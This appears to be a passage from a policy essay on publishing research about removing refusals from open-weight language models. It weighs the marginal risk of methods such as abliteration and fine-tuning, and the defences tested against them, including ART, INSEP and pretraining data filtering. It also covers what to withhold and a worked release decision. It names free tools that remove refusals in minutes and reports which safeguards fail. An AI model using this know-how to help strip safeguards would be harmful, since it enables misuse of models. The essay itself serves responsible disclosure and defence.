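Later publications save less time. The first cuts 20 hours from the job, and the ninth cuts 3.4, from 16.8 hours to 13.4. But if many people would give up on anything that took longer than 15 hours, the ninth gives all of them access at once. The hours saved are therefore a poor guide to how many people gain access, and a reviewer who knows only that a method is "slightly easier" can't tell whether it brings the job under such a limit.

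The usual reply is that rejecting one paper would not stop the others. If an editor rejects one of the ten papers and the other nine appear, the job takes 13.4 hours instead of 10.7. If another team publishes the rejected method six months later, even that difference disappears. Withdrawing the tenth paper would not restore the 89 hours cut from the job, and it would be a mistake to hold its author responsible for all of them.

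This reply is sound when the publications are independent of one another, but the tutorials, scripts and automated tools for abliteration all grew out of one finding. Suppose that four of the ten publications in the example build on an earlier one and would never have appeared without it. Rejecting the earlier one then prevents five reductions, and the job still takes about 33 hours. An early finding that opens a new line of work can therefore matter much more than the time it saves directly would suggest, while a late refinement that nobody builds on can matter less. However, the consequences of an early finding are also the hardest to foresee, and someone else may make the same discovery.

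Assessors could measure each new method against the effort needed to remove refusals on a fixed date, such as the start of 2024, as well as against the best method available the day before publication. The fixed-date comparison would show a conference, funder or government how much the whole series of methods has reduced that effort. For an author deciding whether to publish a single paper, the comparison with the day before is still the right one, because it measures what that decision can change.

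A cumulative budget goes further and limits the total. In the example, a conference might decide that its papers should not together bring the job below 50 hours. Three publications would leave 51 hours, so it would accept three and reject the fourth, even though the fourth is no worse than the first. This would stop the gradual reduction in hours that case-by-case judgement allows. It would also reward speed over value, since three trivial papers could use up the budget before an important one was submitted. A fairer version would reserve part of the budget for work with large benefits to defenders.

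No single body controls the sequence of papers and tools. A conference can reject papers, but Heretic did not need a conference's approval, and Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available even if sites such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models. A budget that binds only academics would not cover the most convenient tools.

A free tool can now remove refusals from some models in minutes. For these models, any limit on how far publications may reduce the effort of removing refusals, measured from 2023, was exceeded long ago. Enforcing it now would block every new paper on those models, even though each paper would save misusers only a few minutes. A limit could do more for models whose refusals are still difficult to remove, because the models are large or developers have hardened them, since removing those refusals still takes most of the effort it did.

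## What publication gives defenders

The formula for added harm counts only what misusers gain, but supporters of publication argue that defenders gain too. Developers can test their models against a published method, and researchers can build safeguards that survive it. Policymakers learn what refusal training fails to protect, and scientists learn more about how models work. These benefits are all plausible, but like harms, they must be compared with what would have happened without publication. A benefit counts only if defenders would otherwise have lacked the information or got it later.

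### When knowledge favours the defender

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders would each have had the knowledge without publication, and whether each can use it. For defenders, they also ask how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw without the publication. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the vendor first, allow time for a patch, and then publish.

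Publishing a flaw in locks can do little for defenders, because the flaw may be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective fix short of giving up master keys, which meant changing the locks in each building.

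Nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies with products built on a released model also inherit its flaws. Attackers can use a refusal-removal method on every vulnerable model from the day the method is published, but defenders benefit only if developers find a defence and use it in later models.

The delayed gain may still be worthwhile. Open-weight models improve quickly, so someone who wants the best model for misuse will soon want a newer one. If newer models resist refusal removal, older models whose refusals have been removed will become less appealing, though they will remain just as capable.

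Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They were thinking mainly of misuses such as faked voices, which exploit habits that people cannot easily change. Refusal removal exploits a technical weakness, so a technical fix is conceivable.

### Whether developers use what they learn

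Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing the effects of tampering with its model, gpt-oss. None of the developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering, though six said something about selecting training data for safety. Developers may do more than they report, but two years after cheap fine-tuning methods became public in 2023, most of them had published no evidence of testing or training their models against tampering.

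Young's comparison of older and newer models also suggests that developers have not widely adopted the published defences. If they had, refusals should have been consistently harder to remove from newer releases, but they were not. This evidence is weaker, because changes in a model's design can also make removal easier or harder.

Research from the AI company Reflection is more encouraging. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove a dangerous capability from an already trained model, so that little of it would remain for an attacker who stripped the model's refusals. They used public models of up to 8 billion parameters and substituted harmless knowledge, such as geography and the programming language Perl, for dangerous knowledge. They then attacked the modified models with fine-tuning and abliteration.

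No technique met all the requirements. In one experiment, five models that had lost much of their skill in Perl each regained at least half of the loss after training on eight examples. In another, two models refused all 159 geography questions but picked the right answer about 91% of the time when it was on a list of candidates, compared with 96% for the unaltered model. The geography result is less striking because the small model that supplied the candidates did about as well by itself across the full set of questions.

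Proud and Fram conclude that deleting a capability after training is not yet enough on its own to show that an open-weight release is safe. A developer who knows this before a release can avoid relying on such a safeguard, which is the benefit supporters of publication have in mind. But Proud and Fram used kinds of attack that had been public for at least two years. A new method would have helped them only if it broke something the older ones could not.

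### Safeguards built against abliteration

Researchers have built several defences on the finding that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes an early one, based on the observation that most refusals are short and alike. The researchers trained three small models to give longer refusals that introduce the topic, decline and explain why. In the paper's own tests, the models' refusal scores stayed between 91% and 97% after abliteration.

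*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, the 2026 Carnegie Mellon University paper that exposed the weakness of earlier defences, also introduced abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). ART simulates abliteration during training and penalises the model for any harmful answers it would then give. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, it cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using ART alone and combined with TAR, an earlier defence against fine-tuning.

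| Added safeguard | Success rate of abliteration | Success rate of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 77% |
| ART | 65% | 77% |
| TAR | 83% | 50% |
| TAR and ART | 67% | 43% |

ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, and even with both defences, abliteration still worked on two-thirds of the harmful requests. The test is demanding because it counts the attack as successful on a request if any of its many variants gets a harmful answer. ART also made the small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

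Defences of this kind have done poorly in outside tests. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the bank JPMorgan Chase, compares six published defences with the team's own, also called INSEP, which makes it harder for an attacker to locate what abliteration removes. The team tested eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters against four forms of abliteration and one attack that doesn't change the weights. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it avoided harmful answers under attack and stayed coherent and useful. Undefended models averaged 0.47, models defended with ART 0.56, and models defended with INSEP 0.80.

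Each of the six rival defences did worse than no defence on at least one model. Young reported that ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing under a simulated attack, cut the success rate of abliteration from 53% to 10% on one Llama model. In the new tests, it scored below the undefended model on five of the eight models. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) reported gains in refusal of about 2 points on one model and 15 on another. When Brugere and colleagues tried Truong's defence on a small Gemma model, the model gave almost no harmful answers, but mainly because it had stopped making sense. Only 17% of its responses addressed the question.

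Others need to check INSEP's score, since the same team designed the defence and the tests. The team did not test the defence against fine-tuning, or against an attacker who adapts abliteration to the defended model. Leaving out fine-tuning could matter a great deal. In a separate experiment, Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing under abliteration. All three still refused at least 89% of the time after abliteration, but eight steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove the refusals from all of them.

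An attacker can still use fine-tuning to remove refusals from a model hardened against abliteration. The defence might still stop hobbyists who depend on automatic abliteration tools, at least until someone makes fine-tuning equally convenient.

Only some of this defensive work should count as a benefit of publishing abliteration. If a defence stops only abliteration, it partly repairs the damage that publication did, and it is a net gain only against people who would have had the method anyway. Publication deserves more credit when the defence also stops unpublished methods, or when the work reveals that a trusted safeguard never worked.

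Brugere and colleagues showed that some defences do not work, and they did not need a new attack to do it. They concede that their results could help an attacker choose a target, but argue that withholding the results would leave people relying on those defences.

### Safety measures during pretraining

If a model's refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to change what the model learns during pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety measures taken at that stage survive abliteration better than refusals added later. It used six versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, that combined up to four measures: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational material, labelling harmful passages and adding examples of refusals. It also tested four ordinary models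 for comparison. Each of the ten models was given 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after abliteration.

The version with all four measures lost the fewest refusals after abliteration. The version with only filtering and rewriting initially refused more harmful requests than any other, but abliteration removed many of those refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues think combining all four measures spreads the signs of danger across many of the model's internal features, so that removing one feature weakens refusal less.

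The study is small, used only one simple form of abliteration, and did not include tests of fine-tuning. Qwen3, one of the ordinary models, lost no refusals, so a better-tuned attack might have done more harm to the others too. Agnihotri and colleagues call training on refusals alone the most fragile approach, though none of their six versions isolated it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) focused on what a model knows instead of what it refuses. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then decided which of them to drop. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training,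 and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Abliteration can't expose knowledge that a model doesn't have.

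The approach has several weaknesses:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a web search. A second safeguard, added after training, helped with this, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.
- The fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the harder thing to get, and note that a harmless set of such material, with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.
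- Filtering seems to work for specialised facts but not for general tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests.
- The models were small, had no training as chatbots and faced only multiple-choice tests.

Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. This gap is serious because the best open-weight models now look most dangerous in hacking.

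Published removal methods helped prompt this work. O'Brien and colleagues turned to pretraining because many studies had shown that fine-tuning could undo other safeguards. But by 2025 there were already enough of these studies to establish the problem, and one more method would hardly have changed their plans.

### What policymakers and scientists learn

Research on refusal removal has reached policy advisers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that worst-case assessments have to cover malicious fine-tuning because people can tamper with open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites the fine-tuning studies of 2023 to support its proposal to limit access to the most capable systems. It also notes that in 2024 the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare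 to monitor them and act if necessary.

These documents need only the fact that removal works and takes little effort, which older papers had already established. A new method informs policy if it changes somebody's judgement, for instance by defeating a safeguard that a regulator was about to accept as adequate. Even then, the regulator only needs to know how well the method works and how much effort it takes, not how to carry it out.

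The scientific benefit is easier to see with abliteration, because other researchers could test the claim by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single feature of a model's internal activity. Some have since found several independent features that control refusal. Brugere and colleagues also cite work that found distinct features with almost the same effect on how often a model refuses. Young cites evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

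Understanding how refusal works has value apart from security. Shevlane and Dafoe leave this value out of their framework and say that anyone deciding on publication must weigh it separately, so a paper could slightly increase misuse and still be worth publishing. But a method that only works faster or on more models, without explaining anything, offers little of this benefit.

### Telling only the developers

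If a new method is mainly useful for improving future models, its author could just send it to their developers. This would work best shortly before a release, when the developer can still retrain the model. For models already in circulation, delaying publication postpones misuse but doesn't let anyone fix them.

Private reports do not always get a useful response. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how researchers tried to warn companies about a jailbreak of their closed models. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the report on. Elsewhere they got no meaningful feedback and found no other channel for reporting jailbreaks, so they wrote to people whose addresses were listed on Anthropic's papers, and one replied. The researchers withheld their findings to give the companies time, while acknowledging that such weaknesses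 are hard to fix.

A researcher who develops a refusal-removal method would have to reach many more developers, in several countries. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

Confidential warnings to companies such as Meta or Alibaba would also have left out most of the people behind the defences described above. ART came from a university, INSEP came from a bank, and Truong works independently. *Deep Ignorance* was a joint project of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. Small developers who adapt other companies' models would not have been warned either, and the public would have had no way to check companies' claims about their safeguards.

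This reply is convincing as a case for publishing the finding that a safeguard fails, because outsiders need to know that to look for something better. It is less convincing as a case for publishing a ready-to-use tool, although defenders use those too. Brugere and colleagues, for example, tested every defence against Heretic. Shevlane and Dafoe mention a middle course, in which researchers share sensitive material only among themselves.

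### A test for authors

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models and defences against them, makes the familiar argument that a clear overview of published attacks helps defenders, evaluators and policymakers more than it helps adversaries, who could read several dozen papers for themselves. This is true of determined experts. The argument doesn't account for people who might read one survey but would never read dozens of papers, although this survey reduces the danger by leaving out harmful prompts and attack code.

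An author can make the case more precisely by naming the defender, what that defender will do with the information, and which details the task requires. For a refusal-removal method, the answers might look like this:

| Defender | What they will do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A developer about to release a model | Test the model and retrain it if it fails | The full method, before the release |
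| A researcher working on a safeguard | Check whether the safeguard survives | Enough detail to reproduce the method |
| A company choosing between safeguards | Reject those that fail | Results for each safeguard and model |
| A policymaker | Decide how far to rely on refusals | The success rate, cost and skill required |

The first column has to name a more specific group than "the research community." The second has to name something that group could not do just as well with an older method. For example, a paper might present a slightly faster way to remove refusals from models when free tools already do so in minutes. No developer would test differently because of it, and no policymaker would change a decision, so publishing it would have almost no defensive value.

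Suppose the method defeats INSEP on all eight models. A developer who had planned to rely on INSEP would have to reconsider, and could do so from a page of results. The researchers at JPMorgan Chase would want enough detail to reproduce the attack.

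## Which parts to publish and which to withhold

A project on refusal removal can produce a finding, a description of the method, code, test prompts, the model's answers, training data and altered weights. Authors can decide separately whether to publish each one, though people often argue about publication as if all of them had to come out together. The method may add almost nothing to what misusers already have, while the files from testing it add much more.

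### Direct misuse and replication

Lermen and colleagues divided the risk of their 2023 work on Llama 2 into *direct misuse*, in which someone gets hold of the researchers' altered model, and *misuse via replication*, in which someone repeats the work and misuses the resulting model.

Researchers can prevent most direct misuse by keeping the altered weights private and securing the computers that hold them. To make replication harder, they also have to leave out what a reader would need to repeat the work. Lermen and colleagues did both, withholding the weights, the training data and the exact method. They offered one set of test prompts on request and published some of the altered model's answers with a warning to readers.

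The forum version of the paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), explains the researchers' reasoning more fully. They considered the risk of direct misuse low because of their precautions and because other people had already released versions of Llama 2 that complied with most harmful prompts. On replication, they believed that publishing the basic idea, the cost and the results was enough to make their point, but acknowledged that even this might inspire imitators.

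The published text can also cause harm directly, which neither category covers. A dangerous answer printed in an appendix can help someone misuse it without running a model, and a cruel answer can distress a reader. Authors need to check for this even when they are sure nobody could repeat the work.

### The finding, the description and the code

The finding that refusal removal works on particular models, at a stated cost and success rate, shows misusers which models are worth trying. This is rarely new information, because people have known since 2023 that ordinary open-weight models lose their refusals easily, but it could matter for a model with a reputation for resisting removal. Companies also need the finding to learn that a safeguard they rely on has failed. Authors can delay publishing it or leave out the names of the affected models, but without the names a company can't tell whether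 its own model is one of them.

A description of the method lets an expert rebuild it, but most hobbyists need more help. Readers also use the description to judge whether the result is real and whether the researchers compared the method fairly with older ones. Lermen and colleagues named their general technique but left out the details, so a reader can judge whether the claim is plausible but can't find mistakes in how the team did the work.

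Code saves a hobbyist most of the effort. It also specifies details that a written description leaves open, and those details can explain why results differ. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compared a new form of abliteration with the 2024 version by Arditi and colleagues. On one Llama 2 model, the new method succeeded on 59% of harmful requests and the older one on none. But Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6% for that model, which Piras and colleagues could not reproduce. The improvement is therefore 59 percentage points by the later team's measurements, but about 37 if the original figure is right. That difference matters for estimating marginal risk, and because both teams published code, other researchers can investigate why the older method's results differ.

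Authors can also publish the code that tests a model and withhold the code that removes its refusals. Readers can then check the scoring and apply it to older methods, but they have to trust the reported results for the new method.

### Prompts, answers and training data

A list of crude harmful requests is of little use to someone planning misuse, since anyone can think of them. A list written by specialists may be more useful, because it can show a beginner which questions to ask. Abliteration also requires a set of harmful requests. Publishing one therefore saves some work, although several are already public.

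Published test prompts can also leak into training data. Developers may collect them along with other text from the web, and a later model may learn to refuse those exact requests while still answering similar ones. The model would then look safer on the test than it is. Researchers sometimes put an unusual string of characters in test files so that developers can filter them out, but this works only if developers look for the string.

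Readers benefit from seeing the prompts because a test set can be worse than its size suggests. In a public set of 520 requests, Lermen and colleagues found 24 slight variations on a single request and too few requests about large-scale dangers. A summary might not have revealed this. They then created their own set of 783 requests. The forum version gives the number in each of seven categories, but readers can't tell from these counts whether the new set is repetitive too. One reader asked whether they would release the new set, since it might give safety researchers a better test.

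The altered model's answers are the most direct evidence that the method works, but they can also be the most dangerous text in the project. Someone who wants to cause harm can follow a correct, detailed answer without a model or the hardware to run one. Published answers may also end up in the training data of later models, making it harder for developers to keep hazardous material out of pretraining.

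If authors publish only a count of refusals, readers have to trust it. The two versions of the Llama 2 study report different counts for the unaltered 70-billion-parameter model. Out of 783 harmful questions, the model refused 618 (79%) in the forum version and 744 (95%) in the paper. The altered model refused three in the forum version and five in the paper. The paper's count of five includes a check by a person who read every answer. These differences don't change the study's conclusion, but readers can't tell from the totals alone why the counts for the unaltered model differ by 126.

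Authors can publish scores by subject instead of the model's answers. They can also have people check a random sample of the automatic judge's verdicts, and report how often the people agreed with it. Without the answers, though, readers cannot notice errors that nobody was looking for. Authors can instead demonstrate the method on a model trained to refuse harmless questions, as Nikolić and colleagues did with maths problems. Anyone can safely read those answers, but the method may work less well on a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

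Fine-tuning data for refusal removal consists of harmful requests paired with full answers, so publishing it carries the risks of both. Good data also takes effort to make, and publishing it saves that effort for people who want to remove refusals from other models. Readers would want the data to check whether the result depended on unusually good examples. Authors can partly address this by stating the dataset's size, what subjects it covers and how they made it.

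### Altered weights

Anyone who can run a model can use altered weights, and nobody can recall them once they are published. Publishing them gives a model with its refusals removed to the largest group of potential misusers, those who can download a model but can't alter one themselves.

How much the modified weights help a reader check the work depends on what else the authors publish. If the method and code are public, a reader with suitable hardware can make another copy of the weights. If the method and code are secret, the weights may be the only way to test the claim, but releasing them would give misusers the benefit of the method anyway. Some methods store the change in a small separate file added to the original model, and sharing that file has the same effect as sharing the weights.

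An outside evaluator could instead test the altered model on the researchers' own computers and publish the results. This would confirm the refusal rate and the model's general ability, but it would not help scientists who want to study what changed inside the model. The forum version of the post said the team would not release the weights to anyone outside the group, even privately. When a reader suggested studying those internal changes, however, a reply that appears to come from one of the researchers offered access after asking about the reader's background. A written rule on who could have access, and for what, might have avoided the contradiction.

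### What researchers have released

Practice varies widely, even among projects that produced similar things.

| Work | Released | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | General technique, cost, results and some answers | Weights, training data and exact method; test prompts available on request |
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Method, code and some answers | Nothing mentioned in the passage on ethics |
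| OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, 2025 | Original weights and an account of the tests | Weights from the hostile fine-tuning |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025 | Code for removal and testing, 71 harmful requests with answers, and 1,111 test questions | Answers to the 1,111 test questions |
| Piras and colleagues, 2025 | Method and code | Nothing mentioned in the main text |
| *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks*, 2026 | Findings about a jailbreak, after a delay | The findings, while companies had time to respond |
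| *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, 2026 | A survey of published attacks | Harmful prompts and attack code |

Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI released a toolkit for removing refusals and measuring the effect. They withheld the answers to their test questions to avoid "information hazards", meaning harm that true information can enable. Users lose little without these answers, because the toolkit uses another model to judge whether an answer complies. The 71 requests they released with answers are more useful to the toolkit, since 51 of them are training examples for simulating a deliberate fine-tuning attack. But some of the 71 concern weapons, so the same worry applies to their answers.

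In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) defend releasing their toolkit by comparing it to AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition models. They credit such standard attacks with speeding up work on defences and hope their toolkit will do the same for open-weight models. The toolkit probably added little risk, because it combined refusal-removal methods that were already public, and an easier tool, Heretic, appeared a few months later.

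Piras and colleagues had more reason than most to discuss misuse. One of their eight models had an added defence, and their method had a 26% success rate on it, compared with 5% for older abliteration. In the main text, they present the work as a way to study and improve safeguards, but do not discuss what a misuser might gain from the code.

### Objections to withholding

Withholding makes a result harder to check, as the disagreement over the Llama 2 model shows. It also favours researchers who know the authors, since they are the most likely to ask for the missing files and get them. Withholding altered weights and dangerous answers, which most readers don't need, is easier to defend than withholding code.

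Another objection is that withholding achieves little if others can easily recreate what is missing. The history of fine-tuning supports this. Yang and colleagues independently reached similar results at the same time as Lermen and colleagues. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues repeated the result on a smaller model, using a small set of harmful requests and answers they had made themselves. By 2025 the FAR.AI toolkit offered the same general kind of fine-tuning, ready to run. Lermen and colleagues kept their method and data private, but any protection this gave lasted two years at most.

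But all these people were researchers. Their ability to rebuild the method doesn't show that a hobbyist could have done so in 2023, and a delay of even a year may prevent some harm. The argument is also weaker for altered weights, because another team that can make a model with its refusals removed won't necessarily upload it.

Researchers can also be inconsistent about what they withhold. Lermen and colleagues kept their method private but printed harmful answers from their model, some of which could hurt a vulnerable reader. A mixed policy can be reasonable, since the parts of a project carry different risks. These answers came from a 2023 model and were unlikely to give anyone much practical help, and they made the problem vivid to readers who might have ignored a percentage. But one or two mild or shortened examples would have made the same point.

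Some critics think researchers should withhold even the finding. One reader of the forum version had independently noticed the same weakness and kept quiet, believing it wrong to draw attention to a safety problem without offering a solution. Another reader's team planned to take its results privately to politicians. Someone, apparently Lermen, replied that somebody first had to state clearly that current safety training did not withstand fine-tuning. Public studies of this kind later helped prompt the work on filtering pretraining data, which supports that reply.

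### Options between full release and secrecy

Summary statistics are a suitable way to report prompts and answers. A single success rate hides differences between models and subjects, so the statistics are most useful when authors break them down by both and explain how they counted refusals.

**Redaction** removes the details that someone could act on and leaves the rest of an answer readable. Readers can see the answer's tone and structure, but they can't check whether the missing details were correct. If a capable model could fill the gaps, a redacted set of instructions may work as a template, and a short description by an expert would be safer.

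Lermen and colleagues chose **access on request** for their test prompts. This allows serious checking without making the files public. However, access depends on the authors, who may stop answering messages or be unable to confirm who is asking. They can reduce these problems by publishing the conditions for access and naming an institution to handle requests after the project ends.

**Vetted access** adds a check of identity and purpose before anyone gets the material. Anthropic offered its closed model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic could end a user's access at any time because the model ran on the company's own systems. Researchers who hand over a file of altered weights cannot revoke access, so it is safer to let approved users query a hosted version. A hosted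 version still needs a robust check, which the start-up Abliteration's service lacked in September 2026, according to SC Media.

**Staged release** means publishing some parts now and others later. It makes most sense when the delay allows useful work, such as strengthening a model before its release. For a model already in circulation, the delay only postpones misuse.

### What conferences require

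Major conferences leave most of these choices to authors. In its 2025 paper checklist, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors whether they had provided code and data. They could answer "no", and reviewers could not reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code was central to the contribution. NeurIPS also asked about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and suggested usage rules, restricted access and safety filters.

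ICML, another large AI conference, requires a statement on the work's wider impact but accepts a standard sentence when authors see nothing that needs special discussion. Such statements can be thin. The one in the FAR.AI toolkit paper is two sentences about the work's possible benefits.

USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, has stricter rules. For 2025 it required authors to discuss ethics and expected them to share their code and data or justify withholding them.

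An author can therefore withhold dangerous material and still publish at any of these three conferences, as long as the paper explains what is missing and supports its claims without it. None of the conferences has a specific rule for refusal removal, so reviewers must decide whether an explanation is good enough. Their review may also come too late to keep a method from becoming public, as it would have with abliteration.

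### Stripped models on Hugging Face

A dispute over Hugging Face in autumn 2026 shows why it matters whether people can download a model already stripped of its refusals or must strip one themselves. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that in early October the site had removed a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another stripped copy from the same uploader stayed online, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader said this copy refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts continued to offer models explicitly for offensive hacking, and the makers of one model claimed to have tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

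The site's rules help explain the uneven results. The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, in a version dated April 2025 and archived by ConductAtlas, lets the company remove content and close accounts. According to ConductAtlas, the policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content intended to generate malicious code. A general-purpose model with its refusals removed can help with hacking without being designed for it. A moderator who relies on the stated purpose will catch a model advertised for hacking but may miss the same weights uploaded under a neutral name.

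Other parts of the policy require uploaders to reduce the risk that their content could produce child sexual abuse material or support terrorism. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains the rules largely in terms of consent, both to what users see and to how content represents real people. This suits sexual deepfakes better than a language model with its refusals removed, whose possible victims don't appear in the file. The company also reserves the right to act against types of content that the policy doesn't list, but ConductAtlas notes that it gives no criteria for doing so. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion, which makes the process visible but may also draw attention to the model.

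Even strict moderation of uploads would not stop people from removing GLM-5.3's refusals themselves. But few hobbyists have the equipment to do this with such a large model, and an uploaded copy lets everyone else skip that step. Taking down one copy changes little while similar ones remain, and taking down all of them would mainly hinder casual misusers.

A researcher can publish a method and refuse to upload the weights without contradiction. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, considers the possible benefits of models without safeguards too small to justify the risks, and points out that whoever releases such a model loses control of it. Her argument is stronger when the researcher has already published the code, because the weights then give other researchers little that they couldn't produce themselves. Click-through terms don't solve the problem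 unless somebody checks who the users are.

### A worked decision

The model and numbers in this example are invented. A university team has a fine-tuning method that removes refusals from Model H, an open-weight model whose developer hardened it against earlier methods. The method also works on five older models, but no better than free tools. The developer plans to release a successor in six months.

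Suppose 5,000 people want a stripped copy of Model H for a harmful purpose and would download one if it were available. The team estimates how likely somebody is to upload a working copy within a year under each choice of what to publish. To keep the calculation simple, the team ignores the few people who would run the method themselves.

| What the team publishes | Chance of a public copy | Expected number with access | Added by this step |
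|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 750 | |
| The finding | 20% | 1,000 | 250 |
| The description as well | 40% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| The code as well | 60% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| The altered weights as well | 100% | 5,000 | 2,000 |

Stripped copies of the five older models are already online, so the chance is 100% in every row and publishing the method would add nobody. But the same method works on Model H, so the team can't publish it for the older models alone and has to base its decision on Model H.

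The team also has 400 test prompts, thousands of answers and 300 training examples. Specialists in chemistry and hacking wrote 100 of the prompts. The team decides as follows:

| Part | Decision | What a reader checking the work loses |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Publish now, with results for every model | Nothing |
| Description | Send it to the developer now, share it with vetted researchers, and publish it after the successor's release | Up to six months |
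| Code | Publish the scoring code and share the removal code with vetted researchers | The chance to rerun the method without applying |
| Prompts | Publish the 300 ordinary ones and withhold the specialists' 100 | The chance to inspect a quarter of the test |
| Answers | Publish scores by subject and a human check of 200 answers | The chance to find unexpected errors |
| Training data | Publish only its size, subjects and origin | An exact replication |
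| Altered weights | Let an outside evaluator test them, then delete them | Further study of those copies |

Publishing the finding would give an expected 250 more people access. The team accepts this because companies would otherwise keep relying on Model H's defence. Publishing the description would give another 1,000 people access, which is too many to justify publishing it before the successor is released, while the developer can still use it to improve that model. After the release, Model H will be as vulnerable as before, but fewer people should want it if the successor is better.

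The team should agree in advance on what would change its publication plan. If the developer replies that it can't fix the weakness, there is less reason to wait the full six months. If somebody else releases a free tool that works on Model H, a public copy of the model with its refusals removed becomes almost certain whatever the team does, so the team can publish the description and removal code immediately. Even then, the specialists' prompts and the dangerous answers should stay private, because the tool's release would not make them any less dangerous.

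## How developers weigh refusal removal before releasing weights

A developer that plans to release a model's weights has to choose which version of the model to test. The developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI point out that this approach is flawed because it covers only the published version, which people can change after downloading it. Public methods can remove refusals from many models in minutes, so releasing the ordinary version in effect releases the version without refusals too.

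### Testing the model without its refusals

The two versions can get very different results. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. After OpenAI removed its refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%.

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI cautions that jailbreak tests measure resistance to prompts, and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how robust. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the most a capable attacker could get out of the weights.

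An attacker might only remove a model's refusals, which costs a few dollars for many models, or might also train the model further in a dangerous subject, which takes specialists, suitable data and much more computing power. A small developer may be unable to afford a serious attempt at the further training, but it can usually afford to test its own model with the refusals removed. Testing one model is a much smaller job than checking the thousands on a sharing site, which Casper and colleagues note is hard because of the computing power required.

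A new refusal-removal method can invalidate a developer's risk assessment if that assessment relied on the model's refusals. If the developer tested a version with refusals removed, the new method does not affect the assessment unless it produces a more capable model than the one tested. Reviewers can often find out which case applies by reading the documentation of the models the method works on.

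### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

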